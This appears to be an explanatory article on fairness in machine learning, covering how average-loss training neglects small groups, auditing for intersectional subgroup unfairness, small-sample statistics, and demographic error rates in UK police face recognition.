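# Protecting disadvantaged subgroups from models optimised for the whole population: utility mismatch and fairness guarantees

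## How a model can be accurate on average and poor for a small group

Banks, hospitals, employers and police forces use machine-learning models to make or inform decisions about people. Developers usually fit such a model to records of past cases so that it makes as few mistakes as possible over the whole population. The model can still be wrong about many members of a small group, because mistakes about a small group add little to the total. Researchers in algorithmic fairness look for ways to detect and limit these gaps between groups, often through a rule that a regulator or the developer imposes on the model, such as equal approval rates for men and women. These rules can also fail, sometimes in ways that hurt the people they are meant to protect.

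### One bank, two models

A classifier is a rule that assigns each person one of two outcomes. For example, a bank deciding who gets a loan might use one to predict whether an applicant would repay, based on features such as income and credit history. To choose among possible classifiers, the bank assigns each mistake a penalty, called a loss, and keeps the classifier with the lowest average loss over all its past examples. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or, more plainly, average-loss training.

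Now suppose 10,000 people apply, 9,000 from a large group and 1,000 from a small one, and the bank can choose between two models.

| | Error in the large group | Error in the small group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Second model | 8% | 10% | 8.2% |

The average weights each group's error rate by its size, giving 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% for the first model and 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 10% = 8.2% for the second. Training to minimise average loss therefore selects the first. Among 10,000 applicants, the second model would make 200 fewer wrong decisions in the small group but 270 more in the large group. If the small group made up a little over 13% of applicants instead of 10%, the second model would have the lower average, even if both models' error rates for each group stayed the same.

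*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that any move away from the model with the lowest average loss makes at least one group worse off. If no group did worse under the new model and some group did better, the new average would be lower, so the old model could not have had the lowest average. The proof covers only the models the developer can already build, and better data can add a model that is better for every group.

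The imbalance can also grow over time, because people tend to leave a service that keeps making mistakes about them, and the next version is then trained without their data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated this with two groups of equal size and a classifier that at first served both well. Users left in proportion to the mistakes the classifier made about them. By chance, one group ended up with slightly fewer users. Each retraining then favoured the larger group, so the smaller one kept shrinking, and after 500 rounds it had almost vanished from the data.

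### Approval rates, error rates and welfare

A single error figure combines two kinds of mistake. If repayment is the "positive" outcome, lending to somebody who defaults is a false positive, and refusing somebody who would have repaid is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default whom the model wrongly approves. The false negative rate is the share of people who would repay whom it wrongly rejects. Some lenders label default as the positive outcome, which swaps the two names; *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, warns that this often causes confusion.

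Suppose half of each group would repay, and in each group the first model wrongly grants as many loans as it wrongly refuses. Both error rates are then 5% in the large group and 30% in the small one, but the bank still lends to exactly half of each group. It therefore satisfies demographic parity, which requires that groups receive the positive outcome at equal rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out that a bank can meet this requirement while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. They instead proposed equal opportunity, which requires that the qualified members of each group receive the positive outcome at equal rates. The first model fails this requirement because it approves 95% of creditworthy applicants in the large group and only 70% in the small one.

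Neither rate measures what the loan does for the borrower. Economists measure this with utility, which is how much one person gains or loses from a decision, and group welfare, which is the average utility of a group's members under a given model. If a repaid loan counts as +1 for the borrower, a default as −1 and a refusal as 0, the large group's welfare under the first model is 0.45 and the small group's is 0.20. Under the second model, if its mistakes also divide evenly, the figures are 0.42 and 0.40.

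### Why the small group's error is high

In the bank example a better model for the small group was sitting on the shelf. Often there isn't one. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error of each group into parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the systematic error of a model too rigid to express the right rule for the group. Variance is the error that depends on which examples are in the training data. More features can reduce noise, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and more examples can reduce variance.

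The cause people usually think of first is a shortage of training examples, and it is a real one. Chen and colleagues used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. Their fitted curves suggest that a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Collecting extra records from small groups can also improve average performance. *Representation Matters* (2021) shows mathematically that, when groups differ only in size, the training set with the lowest expected average loss gives small groups more than their population share.

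Extra records do not help every group, though. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one subgroup's share of it from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Neither a subgroup's scarcity in the original data nor its poor initial results reliably predicted whether it would gain from a larger share. Alloula and colleagues favour the explanation that a subgroup's share matters when the model's internal representation already separates that subgroup from the rest. They describe their evidence for a causal link as preliminary.

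Noisy features are a harder problem to fix. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit records for 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic data. They found that widely used credit scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the disadvantaged group more weight in training meaningfully reduced the difference. About half of it came from the composition of the credit files, which were often thin, with few loans or few years of history, and changing the training objective cannot supply the missing information. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, equally precise scores across groups would shrink the disparity in approval rates by up to half.

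The same problem occurs in medicine. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) discusses chest X-ray classifiers that did worse on women than on men for some diseases, even when the training data contained only women. One possible reason is that breast tissue partly obscures the chest in these images.

Bad labels are worse than bad features because they can hide the damage. If doctors systematically miss a disease in one group, a model trained on their diagnoses will miss it too, and a test set with the same errors won't reveal the problem. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, simulated this by relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in a range of medical image datasets. Accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount where the images revealed little about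 group membership, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Where group membership was easy to identify from the image, most of the loss in accuracy was in the mislabelled group. A new training objective would not correct this, because it would make the model fit the wrong labels more closely.

A model can harm a small group even when every record is accurate, if the features relate to the outcome differently in that group. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, illustrate this with college admissions. Taking no advanced science courses is informative about a student's talent at a rich suburban high school, but not at a poor city school that offers none. A single model fitted mostly to suburban students will penalise the city students for not taking these courses.

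Their toy example is an extreme case, in which one yes-or-no feature matches the outcome perfectly for a two-thirds majority and is perfectly reversed for the minority. A classifier without access to group membership does best on average by following the feature, which gives no errors in the majority and 100% error in the minority. Minimising the error of whichever group is worse off would instead mean ignoring the feature and giving everyone the same answer, for 50% error in both groups. A classifier that uses group membership makes no errors at all, but Morgenstern and Roth note that the law forbids that input in many settings, including lending and insurance. The ban's effect in practice is an empirical question, and in Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data it was small.

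The toy classifier fails because it is too simple to represent both of the population's rules. A more flexible model could represent both, but training would not necessarily find them. The X-ray classifiers that Petersen and colleagues discuss were flexible, and a patient's sex is easy to detect in such images, yet they still did worse on the under-represented sex than models trained on that sex alone. Training a separate classifier for each group does not always help either. When Chen and colleagues did this, both groups' errors rose because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

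Changing the training objective can therefore help in one kind of case, where the developer could already build a model that serves the group better but minimising average loss doesn't produce it. This happens when one simple model has to compromise between groups, or when a flexible model learns the majority's rule. If the problem is scarce examples, uninformative features or wrong labels, the developer needs better data. Reweighting can give the group's few records more influence on the model, but it doesn't add new records.

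### Two different gaps

It is more useful to compare the small group's 30% error with the lowest error a model could achieve for that group than with the large group's 5%. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) use the term excess loss for a group's loss minus the lowest loss any model of the given type could achieve for that group. The second model has a 10% error for the small group, so at least 20 of the 30 points are avoidable. The 2-point difference between the groups under the second model may or may not be avoidable.

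*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that performance can differ between subgroups even when each has its own optimal predictor, because risk is distributed differently within them. Forcing equal error rates in that situation levels down, making the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group. Konti and colleagues raise a related objection to training that minimises the highest group loss instead of the average. Such training may focus on a group whose loss is high only because its outcomes are hard to predict, and neglect one that the model could serve much better.

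Excess loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe the best achievable loss. Konti and colleagues estimate it by training models on each group alone and testing them on held-out members, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. The margin is wider for groups with fewer patients, so the estimate is least reliable for the small groups that need it most.

Besides this gap between the population's best model and a subgroup's best model, there is a gap between the utility a fairness rule assumes and the utility people have. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, call this second gap the mismatch and prove that it can leave a disadvantaged group worse off after a regulator imposes the rule. They show that demographic parity amounts to equalising group welfare on the assumption that every loan is worth 1 to whoever receives it. Equal opportunity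 assumes that a loan has value only for those who will repay, and rescales welfare so that each group's highest possible welfare is the same. Under the first assumption, the bank's two groups each have a welfare of 0.50, but if defaults count as harm, the figures are 0.45 and 0.20.

Even with no regulator involved, a more accurate model can do less good if the same decision affects some groups more than others. In the example of the two models, if a loan matters 1.5 times as much to members of the small group, for better or worse, because they have nowhere else to borrow, total utility is 4,350 under the first model and 4,380 under the second, although the second makes more errors. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) makes the same point about a diagnostic test. Its two patient groups have the same disease rate and the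 same ideal threshold for treatment, but treatment changes their quality of life by different amounts. The strategy that scores best on net benefit, a standard measure for clinical models, may not give patients the most utility.

Closing one gap does not close the other. For example, a bank could have the best possible classifier for every group and still be subject to a parity rule that counts a loan as a benefit even when it ruins the borrower.

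### What a guarantee has to specify

A fairness guarantee must specify which groups it covers. In the census data, Chen and colleagues found that the model missed 41% of high earners among female managers and executives, compared with 16% among men in the same occupations. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Checking by sex alone would obscure the wider gap among managers and executives. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, note that hospitals often lack the patient records needed for such checks, and test algorithms that search for badly served subgroups without those records.

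A claim that a model disadvantages a group also has to name a measure, because the group that is worse off can depend on which kind of error causes the harm. The same income model made more errors overall for men, and wrongly marked men as high earners over three times as often as women (11% against 3%). But it missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, though the margins of error overlap.

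Whether a model performs poorly for a group also depends on the baseline. Its performance for that group can be compared with its performance for another group, with the best model achievable for the group, or with the model previously in use. A rule that reduces the shortfall against one baseline may increase it against another.

In the bank's case, using the second model would mean wrong decisions for 270 members of the large group. A badly chosen rule places the burden of errors on the protected group. Hardt and colleagues would rather place it on the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better features and data.

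## Auditing every subgroup: a classifier fair by race and by sex but not by both

A developer can find no difference between a model's results for men and women, or between its results for Black and white people, and still have a model that rejects every Black woman. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2022; first presented in 2018) gives the standard example. Half the people in its imaginary population are Black and half are white, half of each race are women, and the classifier accepts only Black men and white women.

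| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every figure in the margins is 50%, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex. If being qualified is a coin flip unrelated to either attribute, its error rates also match between the races and between the sexes. (Kearns and colleagues use the name "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates, not for equal acceptance of qualified people.)

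They call the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. A developer could do it on purpose, but ordinary training can also produce it by accident. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) show the same pattern in a table of hires to explain a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors.

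With two yes-or-no attributes, it is easy to check all four combinations, but the list of groups soon becomes unmanageable as attributes are added. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, count the groups that M such attributes define. There are 2M groups defined by a single attribute and 2^M defined by a full combination. If a description may also leave some attributes out, as "Black women of any age" does, there are 3^M. For 18 attributes, the three counts are 36, 262,144 and about 387 million.

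A developer also cannot promise equal treatment to every conceivable set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule about protected attributes can describe. One kind of rule is a conjunction, such as "Black and female and over 60". Another is a linear threshold, also called a halfspace, which includes everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above a cut-off.

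### A gap multiplied by a group's size

For each group g in the chosen class, Kearns and colleagues multiply two numbers and require the product to stay below a limit:

(g's share of the population) × |overall acceptance rate − g's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

The developer or a regulator picks the limit γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. In the version for false positives, the gap is between false positive rates, and the share includes only group members whose true label is negative.

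Black women in the example make up a quarter of the population, and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Black men, whom the classifier always accepts, get the same score because it depends on the size of the gap and not its direction. The definition compares a group's acceptance rate with the population's, not with the best result a model could achieve for that group. A classifier that rejects everybody scores 0 for every group, so a developer can comply by levelling down.

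Multiplying the score by the population size converts it to a number of people. Among 10,000 applicants, a score of 0.125 means that 1,250 Black women would need a different decision to bring their group up to 50%. A limit of 0.01 allows 100 such decisions, whether they affect 2% of a large group or every member of a small one.

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed when γ = 0.01 |
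|---|---|
| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 2% | 50 percentage points |
| 1% or less | any gap |

A group that makes up 1% of the population scores only about 0.01 even with the largest possible gap, close to 100 percentage points. If the overall acceptance rate is 50%, the group can score at most 0.005. Small groups therefore get almost no protection, for the same reason that average-loss training neglects them.

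Kearns and colleagues chose the weighting for statistical reasons. Nobody can reliably estimate the acceptance rate of a group with three members in the data, so a rule that covered such groups at full strength would be impossible to verify. Hsu and colleagues call the weighting "a concession" to this problem. In return, one sample gives good estimates of all the scores at once. Leaving aside constants and a small extra term, the error in the scores is at most about

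√((d₁ + d₂) × log m / m)

where m is the number of records, and d₁ and d₂ are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and of the groups. The VC dimension measures how many different patterns a class of rules can fit. The number of groups does not appear in the formula, and doubling the number of yes-or-no attributes only about doubles the data required, even though it squares the number of full combinations.

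Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this lowers the standard for the people fairness rules exist to protect. If one group is a tenth the size of another, the rule lets the model treat the smaller group ten times worse. Disadvantaged groups also tend to be under-represented in data, so a group that looks negligible in the records can still contain many people.

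They also argue that the rule discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the records, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the score becomes 0.14, although the model is no worse. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by gradually adding members of small subgroups to the data and retraining the model. The score rose for every small subgroup in two datasets and, at least at first, for nearly all of them in two others. An auditor who knows a group's true share of the population could use that figure instead of its share of the records, which would remove the disincentive but still give a small group little weight.

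Yang and colleagues prove that a model that treats all the full combinations equally also treats the broader groups equally, though not the reverse. This holds for unweighted gaps but can fail for gaps weighted by group size. For example, suppose there are 100 combinations of equal size, 50 of them female, and a classifier accepts all men and no women. Each combination has a weighted gap of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and passes at γ = 0.01, while women as a whole have a weighted gap of 0.25 and fail. An audit therefore has to include the broad groups as well as the narrow ones.

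### Why the search is hard

An auditor can check a short list of groups by computing each group's rate. With hundreds of millions of overlapping groups, the auditor needs a way to find the worst one without checking them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to agnostic learning, a well-studied problem. In agnostic learning, the task is to find a rule from a fixed class that predicts labels better than guessing, even if no rule in the class fits them perfectly.

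The connection comes from treating the classifier's decisions as labels and predicting them from protected attributes alone. In the example, the rule "men get accepted" is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. The rule "everyone except Black women gets accepted" is right for three-quarters of the population. Whenever a classifier accepts exactly half of all people, a group with score s gives a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2s, and here 1/2 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. An accurate rule therefore points to a badly treated (or specially favoured) group, and such a group gives an accurate rule. To audit false positives, the auditor does the same using only people whose true label is negative.

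Agnostic learning is hard even for very simple rules. Kearns and colleagues conclude from earlier results that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations that no efficient algorithm can audit for conjunctions or for linear thresholds. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. One of these earlier results, on more complicated threshold rules, assumed the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released an AI proof of that conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

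These are worst-case results, and auditing might be easier on real data. Hsu and colleagues examined the case where the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, which often makes learning problems easier. This assumption does not help for halfspaces in general. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, or even determine whether a mistreated subgroup exists, if a problem called Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

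They did find an efficient approximate method for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. In a Gaussian population, however, every such group contains exactly half the people, so the method cannot find a minority. Huang and Juba (2026) studied the limits of auditing these groups in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. An efficient audit can come within a fixed margin of the worst subgroup's score, but they proved that, under the same cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a margin that shrinks even slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows.

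Kearns and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the equivalence. Developers successfully use regression, boosting and neural networks on learning problems that are intractable in the worst case, and they can use the same tools to search for mistreated subgroups. If a search finds a subgroup with a large gap, anyone can check the gap, but these tools are not guaranteed to find such a subgroup when one exists.

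### The learner and the auditor

The developer also has to repair the classifier, and a repair for one group can create a problem for another. Kearns and colleagues minimise average error while keeping every group's score at or below γ. They allow the system to pick one of several classifiers at random for each decision. A solution always exists, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every constraint.

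They find the solution by simulating a game between two programs. The Learner chooses classifiers and tries to minimise this quantity, which the Auditor tries to maximise:

average error + the sum over groups of penalty weight × (group's score − γ)

The Auditor sets the penalty weights, which may add up to at most a constant C. A round goes as follows.

1. The Auditor searches for the group whose score exceeds γ by the most and puts the whole weight C on it. If no group exceeds γ, it sets all the weights to zero.
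2. The weights change the cost of mistakes. If the penalised group has too many false positives, each further false positive in that group becomes more expensive. If it has too few, they become cheaper.
3. The Learner trains a classifier to minimise the total cost. This is an ordinary training problem in which some mistakes cost more than others.
4. The Auditor searches again, and the game continues.

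At equilibrium neither program can do better by changing its strategy, and the Learner's lottery over classifiers solves the original problem. If the equilibrium is approximate, with an error of ν, the lottery's average error is within 2ν of the optimum. No group's score exceeds γ by more than (1 + 2ν)/C, so a larger C enforces the limit more strictly.

If each program responded only to the other's latest move, the Learner could keep alternating between two groups, repairing one and damaging the other. Both of the paper's algorithms avoid this by taking earlier rounds into account. In the algorithm with the stronger guarantee, the Learner minimises the total loss over all past rounds plus some random noise, a method called Follow the Perturbed Leader. The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially, but each round requires many training runs.

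For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used a simpler algorithm called fictitious play. In each round, the Learner trains one classifier against the average of all the Auditor's past penalties, and the Auditor audits an equal mixture of all the Learner's past classifiers. Each round takes one training run for the Learner and one for the Auditor, and involves no random noise. The output is the mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. However, the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of rounds.

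Both guarantees also assume that each program solves its problem perfectly, which for the Auditor means solving the hard search problem. In practice, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for both programs. One regression predicts the penalty for answering "yes" for each record, another predicts the penalty for answering "no", and the program picks the answer with the lower predicted penalty.

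### Communities and Crime

Kearns and colleagues tested fictitious play on Communities and Crime, a public dataset of 1,994 records. Each record describes a US community, rather than a person, with 122 features from the census, police surveys and FBI crime statistics. They treated 18 features as protected, mostly the racial make-up of the residents and the police force, and average incomes by race. The task was to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a false positive labels a low-crime community as high-crime. Always predicting "low crime" gives an error of about 0.30.

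They first tried the conventional approach. They split each of the 18 attributes at its mean, which gave 36 groups, and used an existing algorithm to equalise false positive rates across them. After 13 rounds the disparity was below 0.03 for all 36. They then audited the resulting classifier on every group that a linear threshold over the 18 attributes could define. They found a subgroup containing about two-thirds of the communities (a weight of 0.674) whose false positive rate was 0.26 above the overall rate. These were roughly the communities where relatively many police officers were Black or Hispanic, or relatively few were Asian.

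The group the audit found was a majority, as one would expect when the score multiplies each gap by the size of the group. The experiment shows that a model can pass 36 single-attribute checks and still fail badly on a combination of attributes, but it doesn't show that the method finds small groups that a model treats unfairly.

The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Kearns and colleagues describe the gap of 0.26 as a 61% increase, which implies an overall false positive rate of about 43%. Since about 70% of the communities are actually low-crime, false positives alone would produce an error of 0.30, as bad as always answering "low crime". Yet they report that the classifier's error was not far above that of an unconstrained model. The existence of the gap is easier to believe than its exact size, especially since the same team found the pattern again in a study using four datasets.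 *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) reports that classifiers constrained only on single attributes had substantial subgroup unfairness, and that the team's own algorithm removed much of it with a mild loss of accuracy.

On Communities and Crime, they ran the game with limits from γ = 0 to 0.029. Most runs had settled down by 50,000 rounds, though a few had not quite converged by 100,000. The results trace out a frontier of trade-offs:

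| | Error | Worst subgroup score found |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest end | about 0.21 | 0 |
| Loosest end | about 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Always answering "low crime" | about 0.30 | 0 |

Moving from the loosest end of the frontier to the strictest lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points, so about 180 more communities get a wrong label. Even a score of 0.025 would allow a 25-point gap in false positive rates for a group whose true negatives make up 10% of the records. Kearns and colleagues leave the choice of a point on the frontier to policymakers and the people affected.

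All of these results are in-sample. Kearns and colleagues treated the 1,994 records as the entire population and measured error and unfairness on the records they had trained on. They justify this with their theorem that scores on a large enough sample carry over to the population, but this sample is too small for the theorem to help. For linear rules over 122 features and groups over 18 attributes, the VC dimensions add up to 142, and the formula for the sampling error gives about 0.7 before constants, nearly 30 times the largest score on the frontier.

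### Replacing the regression with an exact search

The zero at the strict end of the frontier means only that the regression found no violation. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, tested how much such a search can miss. They wrote the search for the worst subgroup as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, such as whether "female" is part of the group's description. Software for these problems can prove that no group is worse than the one it found. This may take exponential time in the worst case, but real data are often easier.

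They used census records from California. In the largest search, 12 protected attributes defined 56,008,799 possible conjunctions for 138,554 people, about 400 times as many conjunctions as people. On samples of 50,000 records from each of five datasets, the solver found the worst conjunction and proved that it was the worst. When it searched over linear thresholds, as Kearns and colleagues had done, it consistently found subgroups with notably higher scores than their regression did, and five minutes could be enough to do so. A model can therefore pass the regression audit at a given limit γ and still violate that limit. The solver ran out of time on the linear thresholds, so even worse subgroups may exist.

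Němeček and colleagues also trained classifiers this way. The solver proposes a classifier, searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, adds a constraint for that subgroup alone and tries again. It never needed more than 47 constraints, even with millions of possible subgroups. Accuracy was only modestly lower than that of an unconstrained model. On 10,000 held-out records, which provide better evidence than the in-sample frontier, the worst score was slightly above the limit, mostly by less than half.

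It is still evidence about the weighted score. Němeček and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 for four of their datasets and 0.005 for the fifth, so no subgroup with less than 1% of the records (0.5% in the fifth) could trigger a constraint. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get some of their speed from numerical shortcuts, so a report that no violating subgroup exists can occasionally be wrong.

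### Subgroups with too few people

A faster search does not fix the shortage of people in each subgroup. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) converts the 18 protected attributes in the Communities and Crime dataset to yes-or-no values. Of the 262,144 possible combinations, only 1,180 occur in the data, with an average of fewer than two communities each. Only five contain more than 1% of the records.

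Ordinary legal categories lead to the same problem. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities but leaves out age.

Estimates for groups this small are mostly noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a 2026 paper on training with small subgroups, uses a version of the Adult census data with 228 subgroups and reports that they average about 20 people each in the training data, of whom about five have the positive outcome. Suppose each subgroup had exactly five qualified members, and the model accepted qualified people from every subgroup with the same probability of 80%. By chance alone, it would accept three or fewer of the five in about 26% of subgroups. An auditor would see acceptance rates at least 20 points too low in about 60 subgroups, though none of those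 gaps would be real. With 1,000 qualified members in each subgroup, a gap of that size would practically never occur by chance.

Instead of shrinking a small group's gap, an auditor can report how uncertain it is. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum accuracy for every group and comparing it with a margin of error. For a group of n people on whom the model's accuracy is a, the margin is

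1.64 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate on every group, whatever the group's size, and it scores 80% on one of them. If that group has 1,000 people, the margin of error is 2 points and the model clearly passes. If it has 20, the margin is 15 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. The data then show neither that the model is adequate nor that it is inadequate, so an "optimist" passes it and a "pessimist" fails it. The optimist's test gives developers a reason to test on little data, since almost any model will then pass. Himmelreich and colleagues did not see this effect when they varied the amount of data in 18 datasets, where the optimist's measure tended to improve with more data.

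The formula is unreliable for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the model gets that person right, the accuracy is 100% and the margin is zero, which implies complete certainty from a single case. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) therefore uses a standard large-sample test for big subgroups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones. Auditors also need to correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, testing 228 subgroups would produce about 11 false alarms even if there were no real disparities.

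*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* applies the same idea to training. If a developer penalises every gap in the training data, the model loses accuracy by correcting gaps that are only noise. The paper's method, SAFER, mainly penalises the part of each gap that chance cannot explain. If a subgroup's gap is 20 points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 35, the main penalty applies to only 5 points. If the interval runs from −5 to 45, the main penalty is zero. SAFER also applies a small penalty to every gap, significant or not.

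The comparison covers five datasets and, for each method, uses the most accurate model whose average significant gap is at most half that of an ordinary model. Accuracy is measured by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. On the Adult data, SAFER reached 0.383, against 0.411 for a method that penalises every observed gap. On German Credit, with 500 training records, the two were almost equal at 0.535 and 0.536. But when the researchers switched off SAFER's significance threshold on German Credit and raised the fairness penalty, log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as a model that gives everyone a 50% probability. The model had become useless, and almost all the gaps it was trained to remove were indistinguishable from chance.

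SAFER also has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. A real disparity in a small group may never reach statistical significance, and SAFER then does little to correct it. The comparison cannot show how often this happens, because its measure of unfairness also scores such a disparity as zero. Even a severe disadvantage can go undetected in a group with five qualified members, so in practice SAFER can leave the same people unprotected as the weighted score of Kearns and colleagues. But under SAFER, unlike under the weighted score, more data would help such a group even if it remained 1% of the population.

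Kim and colleagues are more explicit that their method leaves some people out. It enforces fairness for single attributes, pairs of attributes, and full combinations of attributes that have enough records. On Communities and Crime, it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and single-attribute fairness than the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues. They say that with limited data, nobody can guarantee fairness for all subgroups. In their experiments, the smallest subgroups remained unprotected even when they lowered the minimum subgroup size.

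The remaining option is to borrow information from related groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and Dudík (2024) fit one regression to all the subgroups instead of estimating the model's performance on each one separately. The estimate for older Black women can then draw on results for other women, other Black people and other older people. They found this considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small subgroups.

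How well this works depends on how much the groups have in common. For the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, a regression with separate effects for race and sex would estimate a 50% acceptance rate in all four subgroups. To do better, it would need a term for the combination of race and sex, and estimating that term requires data on Black women. Herlihy and Dudík use goodness-of-fit tests to check which factors a regression needs, but these tests also have little power when a subgroup has a handful of members.

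## UK police face search and its errors for Black women

British police use face recognition software to search a national database of custody photographs about 25,000 times a month. In a government-commissioned test, the software produced false matches far more often for Black women than for Black men or white women. A check by race alone would have found a problem, but it would have understated the risk to Black women and greatly overstated the risk to Black men. With the imaginary classifier that was fair by race and by sex but not by both together, separate checks by race and by sex would have found no problem at all.

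### How a search works

The Police National Database (PND) pools records from police forces across the UK. It holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. An investigator starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. Cognitec's software compares the probe with the photographs on file, scores each for similarity and returns a candidate list of the best matches. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

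Police can limit the length of the candidate list and set a match threshold, the lowest score at which a photograph may appear on it. With no threshold, every search returns candidates, even if the person in the probe image has never been arrested. A high threshold removes most of the wrong candidates but also some of the right ones.

A false match harms somebody on file, not the person in the probe image. If a burglar has no custody photograph, the software may return one of somebody who looks similar, and that person may become a suspect.

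People on file have not necessarily done anything wrong. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police took a man named Choudhury into custody over a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They have now taken a second photograph, which he fears will lead to more false matches. The search may not have used the PND, but anyone with a photograph in it runs the same kind of risk.

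### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of the test, which used 401 actors, extras and police cadets, including 60 Black women and 51 Black men. They posed for custody-style photographs, ordinary snapshots and selfies. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all of which were real custody photographs. The images were split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

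In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the person in the probe image. With no threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in all but three of these searches, so it was almost equally good at finding people from every group. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the person's photograph out of the database, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

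| Threshold | True matches found (everyone) | False positives (everyone) | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

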